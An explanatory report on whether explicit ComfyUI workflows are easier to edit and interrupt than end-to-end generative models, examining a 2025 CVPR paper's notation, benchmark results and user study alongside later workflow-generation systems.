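# Are explicit symbolic workflows easier to edit and interrupt than end-to-end generative models?

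## Workflows, end-to-end models and what the claim says

Generative AI systems produce images, video, sound, text or 3D models from a request, usually a sentence or two of ordinary language. Developers build them in two broad ways. In a symbolic workflow, a person or a language model writes out the task as named operations, with settings for each and connections that pass one operation's output to another. An end-to-end model is a single trained neural network that turns the request into the result, without intermediate steps that a user can name or alter.

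*Symbolic Representation for Any-to-Any Generative Tasks* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, CVPR 2025) argues that users can edit and interrupt a workflow in ways that an end-to-end model does not permit. Some of this is close to true by definition, because a workflow has named settings and an end-to-end model mostly lacks them. The rest depends on what the user wants to change and on what counts as an interruption.

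### One request, two systems

Suppose a user has a photograph of a beach and another of a space nebula, and wants a single image of a beach with a surreal nebula sky. The supplement to Chen and colleagues' paper includes a workflow for this request. It runs in ComfyUI, an open-source program in which users build workflows by connecting boxes on a canvas. Each box, called a node, performs one operation and has declared inputs, outputs and settings (parameters). A link joins an output to an input. According to ComfyUI's documentation, the two must have compatible data types, so an image output cannot connect to an input that takes a number.

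The beach workflow has 13 nodes and 17 connections. Two nodes load the photographs. A third loads a checkpoint, a file containing the trained weights for all the neural networks the workflow uses. A vision encoder turns each photograph into numbers that represent its content, and a text encoder does the same for the prompt "beach with a surreal nebula sky" and for a negative prompt, "boring, drab", which describes what to avoid. Two more nodes attach the photographs to the prompt, one after the other, each at a strength of 0.5. One node creates a blank 768-by-768-pixel canvas, the sampler node generates the picture on it, and the last two nodes convert the picture to pixels and save it.

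The strength setting controls how much a photograph influences the result. Given the two photographs, a model of this type "picks some concepts from both and makes a coherent image", according to ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI unCLIP Model Examples*. The model therefore generates a new beach rather than overlaying the photographs.

The dependency graph, which Chen and colleagues call the topology, records which node feeds which. A person or a program can use it to work out which nodes a change affects. Changing the strength for the nebula photograph affects four nodes: the one that holds the setting, the sampler, the decoder and the save node. The other nine do not need to run again.

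The connections determine what a workflow does as much as the operations do. The supplement repeats the task in a different notation, also with 13 nodes and 17 connections, but with different prompts ("beautiful photograph" and "bad hands"). In that version, the nebula photograph leads into the sampler's negative input, which is for attributes to exclude, so running it as printed should steer the output away from the nebula.

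An end-to-end system for the same request would be a unified multimodal model, a single model that takes in and produces several kinds of media. With SEED-X, one of the models that Chen and colleagues compared with their own system, the user supplies both photographs and the sentence, and receives a merged picture. The network's computation determines how much nebula goes into the sky. The user has no "strength" setting to adjust, and can only reword the request and try again. Unified models do have some overall settings, such as the guidance scale of 1.75 and the 16 steps that Chen and colleagues used for Show-o, another such model, but these apply to the whole generation and can't be set for one photograph.

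### How the models generate

The sampler node contains a diffusion model, as do many end-to-end image generators. *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Image Generation* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a wave of unified systems that join text encoders to a diffusion network.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the version that matters here. An encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder reverses the compression. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, one of the factors they tested, a picture of 768 by 768 pixels becomes a grid of 96 by 96. In training, random noise ε corrupts the latent by an amount that depends on a step number t. The network ε_θ sees the noisy latent z_t, the step number and an encoded form τ(y) of the request y, and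 learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖².

Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts from noise and applies the network repeatedly, each time removing part of the noise that the network predicts. Each repetition is called a sampling step. Rombach and colleagues cite 25 to 1,000 steps for earlier models, and the beach workflow uses 26. After the last step, the decoder produces the pixels in a single pass.

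Between any two steps, then, the whole unfinished picture exists as a latent. ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Noisy Latent Composition Examples* explains that general shapes, such as poses and subjects, emerge in the first steps. The effect of a change therefore depends on how far the sampler has got. A new prompt could plausibly still move the horizon at step 3, but at step 23 it would mostly change details.

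The starting noise comes from a number called the seed. According to the documentation for *KSampler*, the ComfyUI sampler node used here, the same seed generates identical images, presumably if every other setting also stays the same. The beach workflow picks a new random seed after each run. If a user lowers the nebula strength and runs it again without first fixing the seed, the new strength and the new seed will both change the picture.

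The other common method generates the output one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word in text, or a code for part of a picture. *Recent Advances in Neural Text Generation* (Tang, Guerin and Lin, 2022) describes the loop for text. At step k the model produces an output from its current input, and that output is added to the input for step k+1. Rombach and colleagues describe image generators that work through a compressed picture in the same sequential way. A half-finished token sequence is final up to its last token and empty after it, whereas a half-finished diffusion image covers the whole picture but is noisy throughout.

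### Neural parts on both sides

A "symbolic" workflow can still run neural networks, although the word may suggest otherwise. In the beach workflow, six of the 13 nodes run a neural network: the two vision encodings, the two text encodings, the sampler and the decoder. These six do nearly all of the image generation. The other seven load or save files, set up the canvas or attach settings. All the networks come from one checkpoint file, so this particular workflow is close to a single image model whose components are shown as separate nodes.

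A workflow can also contain an entire end-to-end model as a single node. ComfyUI, for example, offers nodes that call closed commercial models such as Nano Banana. The comparison is therefore between explicit and implicit arrangements of neural parts. An explicit arrangement lets the user change what goes into the denoising network and where its output goes, but it gives no new access to what happens inside the network.

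### Two forms of the claim

Chen and colleagues make the claim in both a strong and a weak form. In the introduction, they write that reliance on implicit neural representations makes neural models "noninterruptible" and "ill-equipped to manage complex, multi-step workflows". In the abstract, they write only that their method offers "greater efficiency, editability, and interruptibility" than existing unified models.

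The strong form is a claim of impossibility, so one end-to-end model that a user can interrupt would refute it. The weak form is a comparison and needs a measure, such as how long an edit takes, how much else it alters, or how much finished work survives a stop. Neither passage defines interrupting.

An older version of the argument comes from research on text generation. Tang and colleagues contrasted traditional pipelines, which turn data into text through separate stages such as data interpretation and document planning, with end-to-end networks. A developer can check a pipeline's intermediate results and change its rules. They argued that interfering directly with a network's layers is hard "because we do not understand what is in the hidden numeric space". They also saw neural pipelines as a middle way. In one story generator, a network predicts keywords, other components retrieve and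 rank matching sentences, and a second network writes the story from them. A person can read and change the keywords or the sentences.

This reasoning supports a narrower claim than the strong form. Nobody can confidently edit a hidden state that nobody understands, but anyone who controls the program can still halt the process that computes it. The program can halt between any two passes of the network, and diffusion models and token-by-token models both make many passes. ComfyUI's published code passes the sampler a callback, a function that lets other code act during sampling. Read literally, the strong form looks wrong. It is harder to dismiss the more charitable reading that users cannot halt an end-to-end model at a point that means something to them, such as after it has processed the beach but before it has determined the sky.

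### Kinds of editing and kinds of interruption

"Editing" can mean two things. A workflow edit changes a node, a parameter or a connection, and then runs the workflow again. For example, if the sky in the finished picture is too busy, the user can lower the nebula strength from 0.5 to 0.3 and generate again. An output edit changes part of a finished result, such as removing a stray figure from the sand while leaving everything else alone.

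The beach workflow has an obvious place to change the strength but none to remove the figure, because no node corresponds to the figure and every new run uses the sampler, which redraws the entire picture. Removing the figure would require adding nodes that mask and repaint a region, or passing the picture to a model that edits images on instruction. A system may therefore be very good at workflow edits without helping with output edits.

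Both need to be checked for unintended change, meaning any difference outside what the user asked to change. This is easier to judge in an output edit, where the user has pointed at a figure, than in a request for "less nebula", which doesn't clearly define what should change.

Interruption can mean stopping, pausing or redirecting a run. A system can stop a run if it periodically checks whether the user has asked it to. To pause a run and later continue it from the same point, the system must also save its state. A diffusion sampler would need to save the latent, the step number, the settings and, with some sampling methods, the source of any remaining random numbers. A token generator would need to save the tokens so far. Redirecting means changing the request or a setting midway and carrying on. It requires everything that pausing does, and also a model that can turn a picture begun under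 a different instruction into something coherent.

The best argument that a workflow is easier to interrupt is that it has natural breaks between its nodes. In the beach workflow, however, the sampler node takes 26 steps, while each encoder and the decoder take one pass each. A stop that took effect only between nodes would usually come too late to save much computation. How well this workflow responds to interruption therefore depends largely on the neural model inside it.

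### Where the idea came from

Researchers were assembling neural parts into explicit structures ten years before the claim took its present form. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) used a grammatical parser to turn each question about an image into a layout of small networks. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules locate the red shapes and the circles, a third shifts attention from the circles to the area above them, a fourth finds where that area overlaps the red shapes, and a fifth checks whether anything is left. Although every module was neural, the team pointed out that users could skip the parser and compose the workflow by hand, by writing a query such as IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog)). In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) replaced the parser with a network that learned to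 predict the layout, and cut errors by nearly half relative to the best attention-based methods on CLEVR, a dataset of compositional questions.

Large language models then made it possible to write the arrangement as a readable program. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VISPROG, in which GPT-3, given a few examples, wrote short Python-like programs whose lines called any of 20 modules, some neural and some ordinary image-processing routines. Asked to replace a BMW with an Audi and a cloudy sky with a clear one, it wrote a program that segments the image, selects the car, repaints it, and then does the same for the sky. Gupta and Kembhavi wrote that a user could inspect the intermediate outputs and "if required, intervene in the reasoning process", which already covers most of the later claim. They emphasised a more modest use, in which people looked at the intermediate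 outputs to find out why a run had failed and then reworded the instruction. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT plan a list of tasks, each with a name, identifier, dependencies and arguments, and then passed the tasks to models from the public repository Hugging Face. Work on VISPROG continues. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (December 2025) has DeepSeek-V3 write the programs and then trains the visual models that they call.

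People who wanted more control over image models created node editors. According to Comfy, no tool in January 2023 could chain two AI models into a repeatable workflow, so a developer in Quebec City wrote ComfyUI in two weeks. On the ComfyUI (2023) blog that May, the developer said that other tools had lacked flexibility. The post also listed ComfyUI's advantages, including that it saves the entire workflow inside every image it generates. Users of these editors drew the graphs themselves. In 2024, systems such as GenAgent began using language models to draw some of them, and Chen and colleagues did the same, using GPT-4o to write the workflows and ComfyUI to run them.

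## The 2025 paper behind the claim and what it tested

*Symbolic Representation for Any-to-Any Generative Tasks* presents a notation for workflows, which Chen and colleagues call A-Language, and a procedure in which a language model turns a user's request into a workflow in that notation. "Any-to-any" means a task can start from any kind of media and produce any other. Most experiments measure whether the workflows run and how people rank the results. The only evidence on editing is two illustrated examples, and no experiment tests interruption.

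### The notation

A-Language describes a generative task t as a triple:

Ω(t) := (F, Φ, T)

F is the set of functions, Φ is the set of their parameters, and T is the topology, meaning the set of connections. In ComfyUI, each function is a node. A function has the form

f_i : I_i × φ_i → O_i

The function takes inputs from I_i, applies the parameter settings φ_i, and produces outputs in O_i. The notation separates inputs from parameters because a function can treat the same input differently under different settings. In the beach workflow, the encoded nebula photograph is an input, and its strength of 0.5 is a parameter.

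A connection has the form

d_k = (f_j, y_j) → (f_i, x_i)

It carries output y_j of function f_j to input x_i of function f_i. Naming only the two functions would not be enough, because a function can have more than one input. The sampler, for example, has a positive and a negative input.

Chen and colleagues then regroup the same information by function:

S = {(f_i, φ_{f_i}, D_i) | f_i ∈ F}

Here D_i is the set of connections that lead into f_i. These sets formally define the dependency graph, and the claim about editing is based on that graph.

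The notation does not specify how large a function should be, and an entire end-to-end model can count as one function. How much a user can change therefore depends on how finely someone has divided the task into functions.

The notation also describes a workflow before it runs, with no symbols for time, a half-finished output or the point that a run has reached. Chen and colleagues require all of a function's parameters to be set before it executes, so that its behaviour is deterministic. Under that rule, a user could change a later node's settings while an earlier node is running, but could not change the sampler's settings between two of its 26 steps. Any further ability to interrupt a run has to come from the program that executes the workflow, in this case ComfyUI.

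### The beach workflow as a listing

The supplement prints the beach workflow in what Chen and colleagues call dataflow syntax, which looks like a short Python program. The first half creates the 13 nodes and gives them their settings. The second half connects them by passing the output of one as an argument to another. The line for the decoder, for instance, is `image_8 = vaedecode_8(samples=latent_3, vae=vae_32)`, which gives the decoder node the sampler's latent and the decoder network from the checkpoint file. Regrouped by function, the whole listing looks like this:

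| Node | Main settings | Incoming connections |
|---|---|---|
| LoadImage (beach) | beach.png | none |
| LoadImage (nebula) | space_nebula.png | none |
| unCLIPCheckpointLoader | sd21-unclip-h.ckpt | none |
| CLIPVisionEncode (beach) | none | vision encoder; beach photograph |
| CLIPVisionEncode (nebula) | none | vision encoder; nebula photograph |
| CLIPTextEncode (prompt) | "beach with a surreal nebula sky" | text encoder |
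| CLIPTextEncode (negative) | "boring, drab" | text encoder |
| unCLIPConditioning (beach) | strength 0.5, noise augmentation 0.4 | encoded prompt; encoded beach |
| unCLIPConditioning (nebula) | strength 0.5, noise augmentation 0.4 | prompt with beach attached; encoded nebula |
| EmptyLatentImage | 768 × 768, one image | none |
| KSampler | 26 steps, guidance 8, denoise 1 | diffusion model; positive prompt; negative prompt; blank latent |
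| VAEDecode | none | finished latent; decoder |
| SaveImage | SpaceBeach | decoded picture |

The last column contains 17 connections, six of which start at the checkpoint loader. Three outputs are unused: a mask from each of the two image loaders, and the checkpoint loader's own name as text.

The sampler receives the prompt and both photographs through its positive input. The noise augmentation setting adds noise to a photograph's encoding. With a denoise setting of 1, the sampler starts from pure noise, so the blank latent contributes only its size.

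Chen and colleagues wrote the same task in two other styles. Declarative syntax registers each node, then uses a separate statement for each connection. Pseudo-natural syntax replaces the programming symbols with phrases such as "with the parameters of". All three styles can express the same triple, but a language model writes some better than others.

### From a request to a workflow

Chen and colleagues did not train GPT-4o further for the job of writing workflows. They describe that job as

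M : (X, s, C) → Ω(t)

where X stands for the user's files, s for the description of the task, and C for constraints, such as which functions are available, which parameter values are valid and which models work together.

GPT-4o first chooses the functions and their settings:

ψ₁ : (X, s, C) → (F, Φ)

For the beach request, this step should produce the 13 nodes, not yet connected. With that list in its prompt, GPT-4o then predicts the connections:

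ψ₂ : (X, s, C, F, Φ) → T

If the workflow fails to compile or run, GPT-4o receives the error and revises the workflow:

Ω_{i+1}(t) = R(Ω_i(t), ε_i)

Here ε_i stands for the problems found in attempt i, and R is the revision, which may change a parameter, add a missing function or reroute a connection. The loop continues until the workflow satisfies the constraints or the loop reaches its maximum number of attempts. A failure to compile or run triggers the loop, so it does not correct a workflow that runs without errors but makes the wrong picture.

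Along with the user's request, the team gave GPT-4o "key functions and parameters", such as which decoder file to use. For each task, the system also retrieved the three most relevant programs from a database of 16 and included them in the prompt as examples. The abstract describes the system as mapping natural-language instructions "directly" to workflows and does not mention this help. A user who did not know which functions mattered would probably have less success than the results below suggest.

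### Whether the workflows ran

The team assembled 120 tasks, ten in each of 12 categories. Five categories start from text and ask for an image, a video, a sound, a 3D mesh, or an image made by merging two model checkpoints. The other seven start from images: filling in an erased region (inpainting), extending an image beyond its borders (outpainting), merging two images, showing an object from a new viewpoint, showing it from several viewpoints, turning an image into a video, and turning an image into a mesh.

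The first measure was whether a workflow compiled and executed in a single run. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used GenAgent, in which several language-model agents build a ComfyUI workflow step by step. They gave GenAgent the key functions too, and up to three rounds of revision.

| System | Compiled | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, declarative syntax | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Chen and colleagues, dataflow syntax | 0.86 | 0.71 |
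| Chen and colleagues, pseudo-natural syntax | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GenAgent | 0.84 | 0.63 |

About 104 of the 120 workflows executed, a rate of 0.87, compared with about 76 for GenAgent. Much of this advantage seems to come from the choice of syntax. With dataflow syntax, which Chen and colleagues trace to VISPROG and GenAgent, their procedure beat GenAgent by only 0.08. Switching to declarative syntax added another 0.16. The syntax mattered most for a few categories. Of the ten text-to-mesh workflows, eight executed in declarative syntax, three in dataflow and none in pseudo-natural.

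The syntax also affected the types of error. GPT-4o produced badly formatted code more often as the syntax became more readable, while more rigid syntax led to gaps and mistakes in the connections. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowledge-Centric Agents for Workflow Generation in ComfyUI* that a misconnected link or an inconsistent parameter can easily stop a workflow from executing.

One sentence in the supplement gives lower averages for declarative syntax, 0.97 for compilation and 0.77 for execution, but the category results in the same document average 0.975 and 0.867. The compilation difference is therefore due to rounding, and 0.77 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.87. Similarly, the printed execution average for pseudo-natural syntax is 0.63, but its category results average 0.69. This does not change the order of the three styles.

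A workflow can execute without doing what the user wanted, for example if a photograph leads into the wrong input. ComfyBench, a public benchmark of 200 generation and editing tasks, also takes the output into account. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ComfyMind*, explain that its pass rate counts workflows that run, while its resolve rate counts outputs that satisfy all the requirements of the task. The benchmark divides its tasks into 100 "vanilla", 60 "complex" and 40 "creative" ones. Chen and colleagues give these resolve rates, in per cent:

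| System | Vanilla | Complex | Creative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, average of three runs | 61.0 | 28.9 | 19.2 | 43.0 |
| ComfyAgent | 46.0 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 32.5 |
| LWM | 24.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 15.5 |
| HuggingGPT | 21.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 11.5 |

ComfyAgent is a workflow-writing system from the group that made GenAgent. The difference between 43.0% and 32.5% is 21 tasks out of 200. The reported error on the 43.0% is ±4.8 points, so the lead is probably real, though the system with that score still failed on more than half of the tasks. Later systems have done far better, and *OmniHarness* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.5%. LWM, an end-to-end model, scored higher than HuggingGPT, which plans tasks explicitly, so an explicit plan did not guarantee a better score.

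The comparison with ComfyAgent may also have been uneven. ComfyAgent's scores match those in Guo and colleagues' table, which suggests that both teams copied them from the original benchmark paper instead of rerunning the system. If so, Chen and colleagues did not give ComfyAgent a list of key functions, and they do not state whether their own system had one on this benchmark.

An ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, shows where the performance came from:

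| Version | Vanilla | Complex | Creative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 56.0 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 41.0 |
| Functions and connections in one stage | 47.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.5 |
| No revision after errors | 32.0 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |

Choosing the functions before the connections helped most on complex tasks, where the resolve rate fell from 28.3% to 10.0% without this step. Removing revision hurt overall performance even more. The system then resolved 44 tasks instead of 82 and did worse than ComfyAgent. GPT-4o's first drafts were evidently often broken, and much of the system's success came from fixing them.

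### How people ranked the results

Chen and colleagues ran the comparison with end-to-end models as a user study with five evaluators, who saw the results in random order and did not know which system had made each one. The evaluators ranked the results twice, once for how well they matched the request and once for quality regardless of the request. For each category, the paper reports the average of the two rankings, where 1 is the best possible score.

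The four end-to-end models were Show-o, SEED-X, LWM and Unified-IO 2. In seven of the 12 categories, none of them has a rank, so the workflow system's score of 1.0 there means only that it had no ranked competitor. The other five categories are more informative:

| Category | Workflow system | End-to-end models |
|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 1.5 | SEED-X 2.0, Show-o 2.8, LWM 4.2, Unified-IO 2 4.5 |
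| Text to audio | 1.0 | Unified-IO 2 2.0 |
| Inpainting | 1.4 | Show-o 1.6 |
| Outpainting | 1.6 | Show-o 1.4 |
| Image merge | 1.8 | SEED-X 1.2 |

The workflow system ranked first in three of these categories and second in the other two. With only two systems, an average rank of 1.8 means that the evaluators put the workflow system first about one time in five. The image merge category includes the beach and the nebula. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues give blending two photographs as an example of a task that end-to-end models do poorly when their training has not covered it. SEED-X evidently handled the task, and the evaluators clearly preferred its pictures.

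The text-to-image results look more one-sided. The workflow system won 94% of comparisons with Show-o and 98% with LWM, though SEED-X was a closer rival. The workflow system's average rank was 1.5 among five systems, so an average of 0.5 competitors ranked above it, and Show-o and LWM account for little of that. If the figures describe the same judgements, SEED-X probably won nearly 40% of its comparisons with the workflow system.

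The team also compared the workflow system's image-to-video results with those of Gen-3, a commercial model from Runway. It won 67% of these comparisons on how well the video matched the request. Gen-3 does not appear in the category rankings, where the workflow system has a perfect 1.0 for image to video.

The systems differed in their neural models as well as their structure, so these rankings are limited evidence of what explicit structure contributes. Chen and colleagues attribute the quality of their results partly to the language model's freedom to call the most specialised functions for each task. Replacing a good video model in a workflow with a poor one would lower the ranking without making the workflow any less explicit. An experiment would have to use the same neural models in the systems it compares to isolate the effect of structure.

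### Coverage without further training

The paper's strongest result is the range of tasks the system handled. Chen and colleagues used one procedure to produce images, video, sound and 3D meshes without training any model. Among the end-to-end models, Show-o is ranked in three categories, SEED-X and Unified-IO 2 in two each, and LWM in one. Others had already trained GPT-4o and the models inside the workflows, but the system does not need a new training run for each new combination of them.

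Chen and colleagues write that their approach "successfully handles all 120 generative tasks". About 16 of the 120 workflows failed to execute in the single-run test, so this claim makes sense only if it refers to the categories or to what the system can do with repeated attempts.

The choice of tasks also favoured workflows. According to the supplement, the categories came from ComfyUI Examples, a public collection of sample workflows, so people had already solved these kinds of tasks with ComfyUI. Some of the requests name ComfyUI operations. Those in the "merge model" category are to merge two checkpoints and generate an image with the result, which makes little sense as a request to a single fixed model. One text-to-audio request specifies an empty latent audio sample as the starting point. Tasks drawn from what people ask chatbots to make would have tested generality more fairly, and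 might have included some for which no suitable node existed.

### The evidence on editing

Chen and colleagues say their experiments demonstrate "modifiability" and "user experience", among other things, and they describe their system as competitive with or better than end-to-end models in editing flexibility. The direct evidence is one figure showing two kinds of edit. In one, a user edits the code to switch the workflow to a different model. In the other, a user changes the text prompt, and the colour of a 3D object changes.

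The prompt example does little to distinguish the two kinds of system, because users of an end-to-end model can also reword their requests. Swapping the model is a better example. A user who likes everything about a workflow except the look of its pictures can replace the checkpoint and keep the rest, but an end-to-end model has no such replaceable part.

Both examples show that an edit is possible, but not how easy it is, because nobody measured how long the edits took, how often they failed or what else they changed in the result. These measurements matter because the effects of editing a workflow can be hard to predict. Li and colleagues observe that small changes to the structure of a ComfyUI workflow "can produce radically different outcomes", and that human designers depend on experience and repeated experiments. The five evaluators looked only at finished outputs and did not operate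 either kind of system.

Some of the other experiments bear indirectly on editing. Inpainting and outpainting both edit an existing picture, and the workflow system and Show-o each narrowly won one of them. The instructions to the evaluators mentioned unintended additions, but the study did not separately measure whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. The ablation is also relevant because each revision of a failed workflow is a workflow edit. The rise from 22.0% to 41.0% shows that GPT-4o could often find and repair a fault in a workflow when it had an error message. This result may not carry over to edits of taste, such as making a sky calmer, because the user has no error message to provide.

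### The evidence on interruption

The claim about interruption has a strong form, a weak form, and a third wording in the conference's poster abstract, which calls the system's interruptibility "robust". No experiment supports any of these versions. Chen and colleagues measured whether workflows compiled, ran and resolved their tasks, and how people ranked the outputs. They did not report stopping a workflow partway, resuming it, or changing a setting while it ran, and they did not try any of this with Show-o or SEED-X. They give no argument or citation specifically for the claim that relying on neural representations makes a model noninterruptible. They may have inferred it from the natural breaks between a workflow's nodes.

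The evidence for greater efficiency has a similar gap, because the only timing experiment compares the system with human ComfyUI experts, not end-to-end models. Chen and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section, where they list computational efficiency, user experience and robustness as future work.

### The age of the comparison and later work

The end-to-end models in the study date from December 2023 to August 2024, and newer ones are much better at following instructions. Guo and colleagues compiled scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. LWM scored 0.47 and SEED-X 0.49, while GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 0.84. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require knowledge of the world, two versions of Show-o scored 0.30 and 0.35, and GPT-Image-1 scored 0.80. The win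 rates of 94% and 98% are therefore weak evidence of how a workflow would compare with an end-to-end model today.

Workflow systems have also improved, and they vary at least as much. On GenEval, ComfyAgent scored 0.32, below both LWM and SEED-X, while Guo and colleagues' own system scored 0.90 and beat GPT-Image-1. Some newer workflows also contain the end-to-end models they compete with. In *SymbOmni*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their workflow system against Google's Nano Banana and also ran a version that used Nano Banana as a component.

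Later research on ComfyUI workflows has mostly ignored the paper by Chen and colleagues. The ComfyBench tables in *ComfyMind*, *SymbOmni* and *OmniHarness* all include ComfyAgent's 32.5%, but none includes the 43.0%. Li and colleagues discuss several earlier systems that generate ComfyUI workflows but do not mention this one. There appears to be no published replication of the 120-task study and no direct criticism of the interruption claim.

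Researchers who prefer workflows now tend to give different reasons. Xu and colleagues argue that end-to-end models offer limited support for checking results and recovering from failures. Liu and colleagues argue that these models start every task from scratch and cannot store a successful method for reuse. Both arguments depend on a program being able to inspect, save and replace parts of a workflow, and both could still hold if end-to-end models can be interrupted.

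## Getting a workflow that runs

With an end-to-end model, a user can begin by typing a sentence. Someone who wants to edit a workflow first needs one that runs. They can build it by hand, adapt a published one, or ask a language model to write it. A fair comparison has to include this work, although a user who keeps reusing the workflow does it only once.

### Building by hand

In the supplement to *Symbolic Representation for Any-to-Any Generative Tasks*, Chen and colleagues timed four experts, each with more than a year of ComfyUI experience, as they built workflows for the paper's 12 kinds of task. Each time ran from when the expert saw the task to when they had a result that matched the instructions. The experts received a list of key functions and parameters and could use any online tool, but they could not copy an existing workflow into their workspace. The results did not have to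 look good.

| Task | Experts, average seconds | Automatic method, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text to audio | 278 | 42 |
| Outpainting | 467 | 30 |
| Inpainting | 497 | 62 |
| Text to image | 537 | 36 |
| Image to video | 590 | 117 |
| New viewpoint | 646 | 38 |
| Merging two checkpoints | 738 | 41 |
| Merging two images | 773 | 80 |
| Text to video | 1,065 | 72 |

Across these nine tasks, the experts took a little over ten minutes on average, and the automatic method took a little under one minute. The experts needed nearly 13 minutes to merge two images, as in the beach example.

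The other three tasks (text to mesh, image to mesh and several viewpoints) have no expert times, and the supplement gives no reason. The automatic method took between 43 and 156 seconds on them. If the experts gave up, the real gap is wider than the table shows. One expert time also seems to be missing for merging checkpoints, because an average of 737.67 seconds is possible with three whole-second times but not with four.

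The automatic method had an important advantage because GPT-4o normally had three similar programs in its prompt, while the experts could not copy an existing workflow. Chen and colleagues chose not to compare the quality of the results, because both sides used ComfyUI. That is a weak reason, since two ComfyUI users can make very different pictures from the same request.

The times leave out installing ComfyUI, downloading models and learning how the nodes work, so a beginner would need far longer than ten minutes.

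### Starting from an existing workflow

Most people would start from a template rather than build a workflow from scratch. Guo and colleagues observe that ComfyUI users typically divide a complex task into smaller ones and choose a template workflow for each. The work is then finding a suitable template and getting it to run on a different computer from the one it was built on.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComfyUI-Copilot*, describe an assistant that helps with both. It sits inside ComfyUI and searches a collection of about 9,000 workflows. A language model first expands the user's request into a more detailed description. The assistant then gives each stored workflow a score:

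score = 0.7 × similarity in meaning + 0.3 × overlap in words

A second model reorders the 30 best matches and picks three to show the user, who can load one onto the canvas with a click.

In a test with 130 requests, the intended workflow was among the three suggestions about 90% of the time. The team wrote those requests by rephrasing the descriptions of stored workflows, which probably made the search easier than with ordinary requests. In actual use, the acceptance rate was 85.9% for suggested workflows and 65.4% for suggested nodes. But accepting a workflow only loads it, so the 85.9% does not measure how many workflows ran or did what the user wanted.

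A downloaded workflow may need an extension or a model file that the user does not have. ComfyUI-Copilot checks for missing nodes and provides links to installation instructions. ComfyUI's documentation has troubleshooting pages for missing models, models with mismatched architectures, and faulty extensions. To find a faulty extension, it recommends disabling all extensions and then repeatedly halving the list of possible causes.

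Published workflows also vary a lot in quality. For *ComfyUI-R1*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 27,000 workflows and kept 3,917 after removing duplicates, workflows that did not meet ComfyUI's execution standards, and workflows with nodes they could not document. Li and colleagues kept 912 of more than 10,000 and called the raw collection "highly noisy and redundant". These figures suggest that a user may have to look at several templates before finding a good one, but they are not failure rates, because both teams also removed many working duplicates. The workflows kept for *ComfyUI-R1* had 21 nodes on average, compared with 13 in the beach workflow.

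### How ComfyBench scores a generated workflow

The usual test for language models that write workflows is *ComfyBench* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which provides 200 tasks, 20 tutorial workflows and documentation for 3,205 nodes. One task is to remove a person from a photograph of a red bridge while preserving the bridge's appearance. "Vanilla" tasks need small changes to a single tutorial workflow, "complex" tasks combine several, and "creative" tasks require something the tutorials do not directly cover.

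A workflow counts towards the pass rate if a ComfyUI server validates it, runs it and returns a success message. For the resolve rate, GPT-4o compares the resulting image, or up to ten frames of a video, with the request.

Xue and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of people on 70 tasks and found a correlation of 0.76. That is good enough to compare systems that differ widely, but GPT-4o will still misjudge some individual pictures.

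Neither measure accounts for the workflow's layout. A tangled workflow with pointless nodes scores as well as a tidy one if both produce the right picture. A high resolve rate therefore means that a user is likely to get a workflow that does the job, but not that the workflow will be easy to change.

### How language models write workflows

GPT-4o scored zero on both measures when given only the task, with no examples. It evidently lacked enough information about ComfyUI's nodes to write a workflow unaided, and every successful system has had to supply that information somehow.

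ComfyAgent, which Xue and colleagues built, starts from the tutorials. A planner picks one as a base, then at each step chooses whether to combine it with another workflow, adapt its details or retrieve more information. Another component checks the result after each combination or adaptation. The language model sees the workflow as Python-like code rather than JSON, the text format in which ComfyUI stores it. In a separate test with a simpler system, switching from JSON to code raised the resolve rate on vanilla tasks from 33% to 41%. *ComfyGPT* (2025) instead uses a list of links, each naming an output and the input it feeds, as its prompts show. When the ComfyUI-R1 team replaced code with a JSON format from ComfyGPT, the share of valid workflows fell slightly, from 95% to 92%.

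ComfyUI-R1 is a much smaller language model, with 7 billion parameters, that Xu and colleagues trained specifically to write workflows. It first learned from existing examples. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote several workflows for each request and received a reward for each one. The reward was −1 if the format was wrong, the connections formed a loop, or the model used a node outside the list it had received. Otherwise it was

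(3 + share of the reference workflow's nodes that the model also chose) / 4

A model could earn the full reward by choosing the right nodes, even if some connections were wrong, and the reward did not depend on the resulting picture. On ComfyBench, ComfyUI-R1 had a pass rate of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for ComfyAgent. The team did not report a resolve rate, so it is unclear whether more of ComfyUI-R1's workflows did what the user asked than ComfyAgent's. ComfyUI-R1 could also draw examples from a collection of nearly 4,000 workflows, while ComfyAgent had 20.

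ComfyMind avoids most of these difficulties by giving the language model a library of working templates, so it doesn't have to write connections. Guo and colleagues made each template do one simple job, such as generating an image from text or making a mask. The language model reads plain descriptions of the templates, chooses one and fills in its inputs. ComfyUI runs it, and a model that can interpret images describes the result before the language model chooses the next template. If a step fails, the language model goes back to the most recent point where it had another option and keeps the earlier results.

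All of ComfyMind's workflows ran, and 83.0% resolved their tasks. They all ran largely because ComfyMind builds them from templates whose internal connections already worked. Li and colleagues object that predefined components limit what such a system can express. These components also affect editing, because the user gets a chain of templates and has to open a template to change anything it does not expose.

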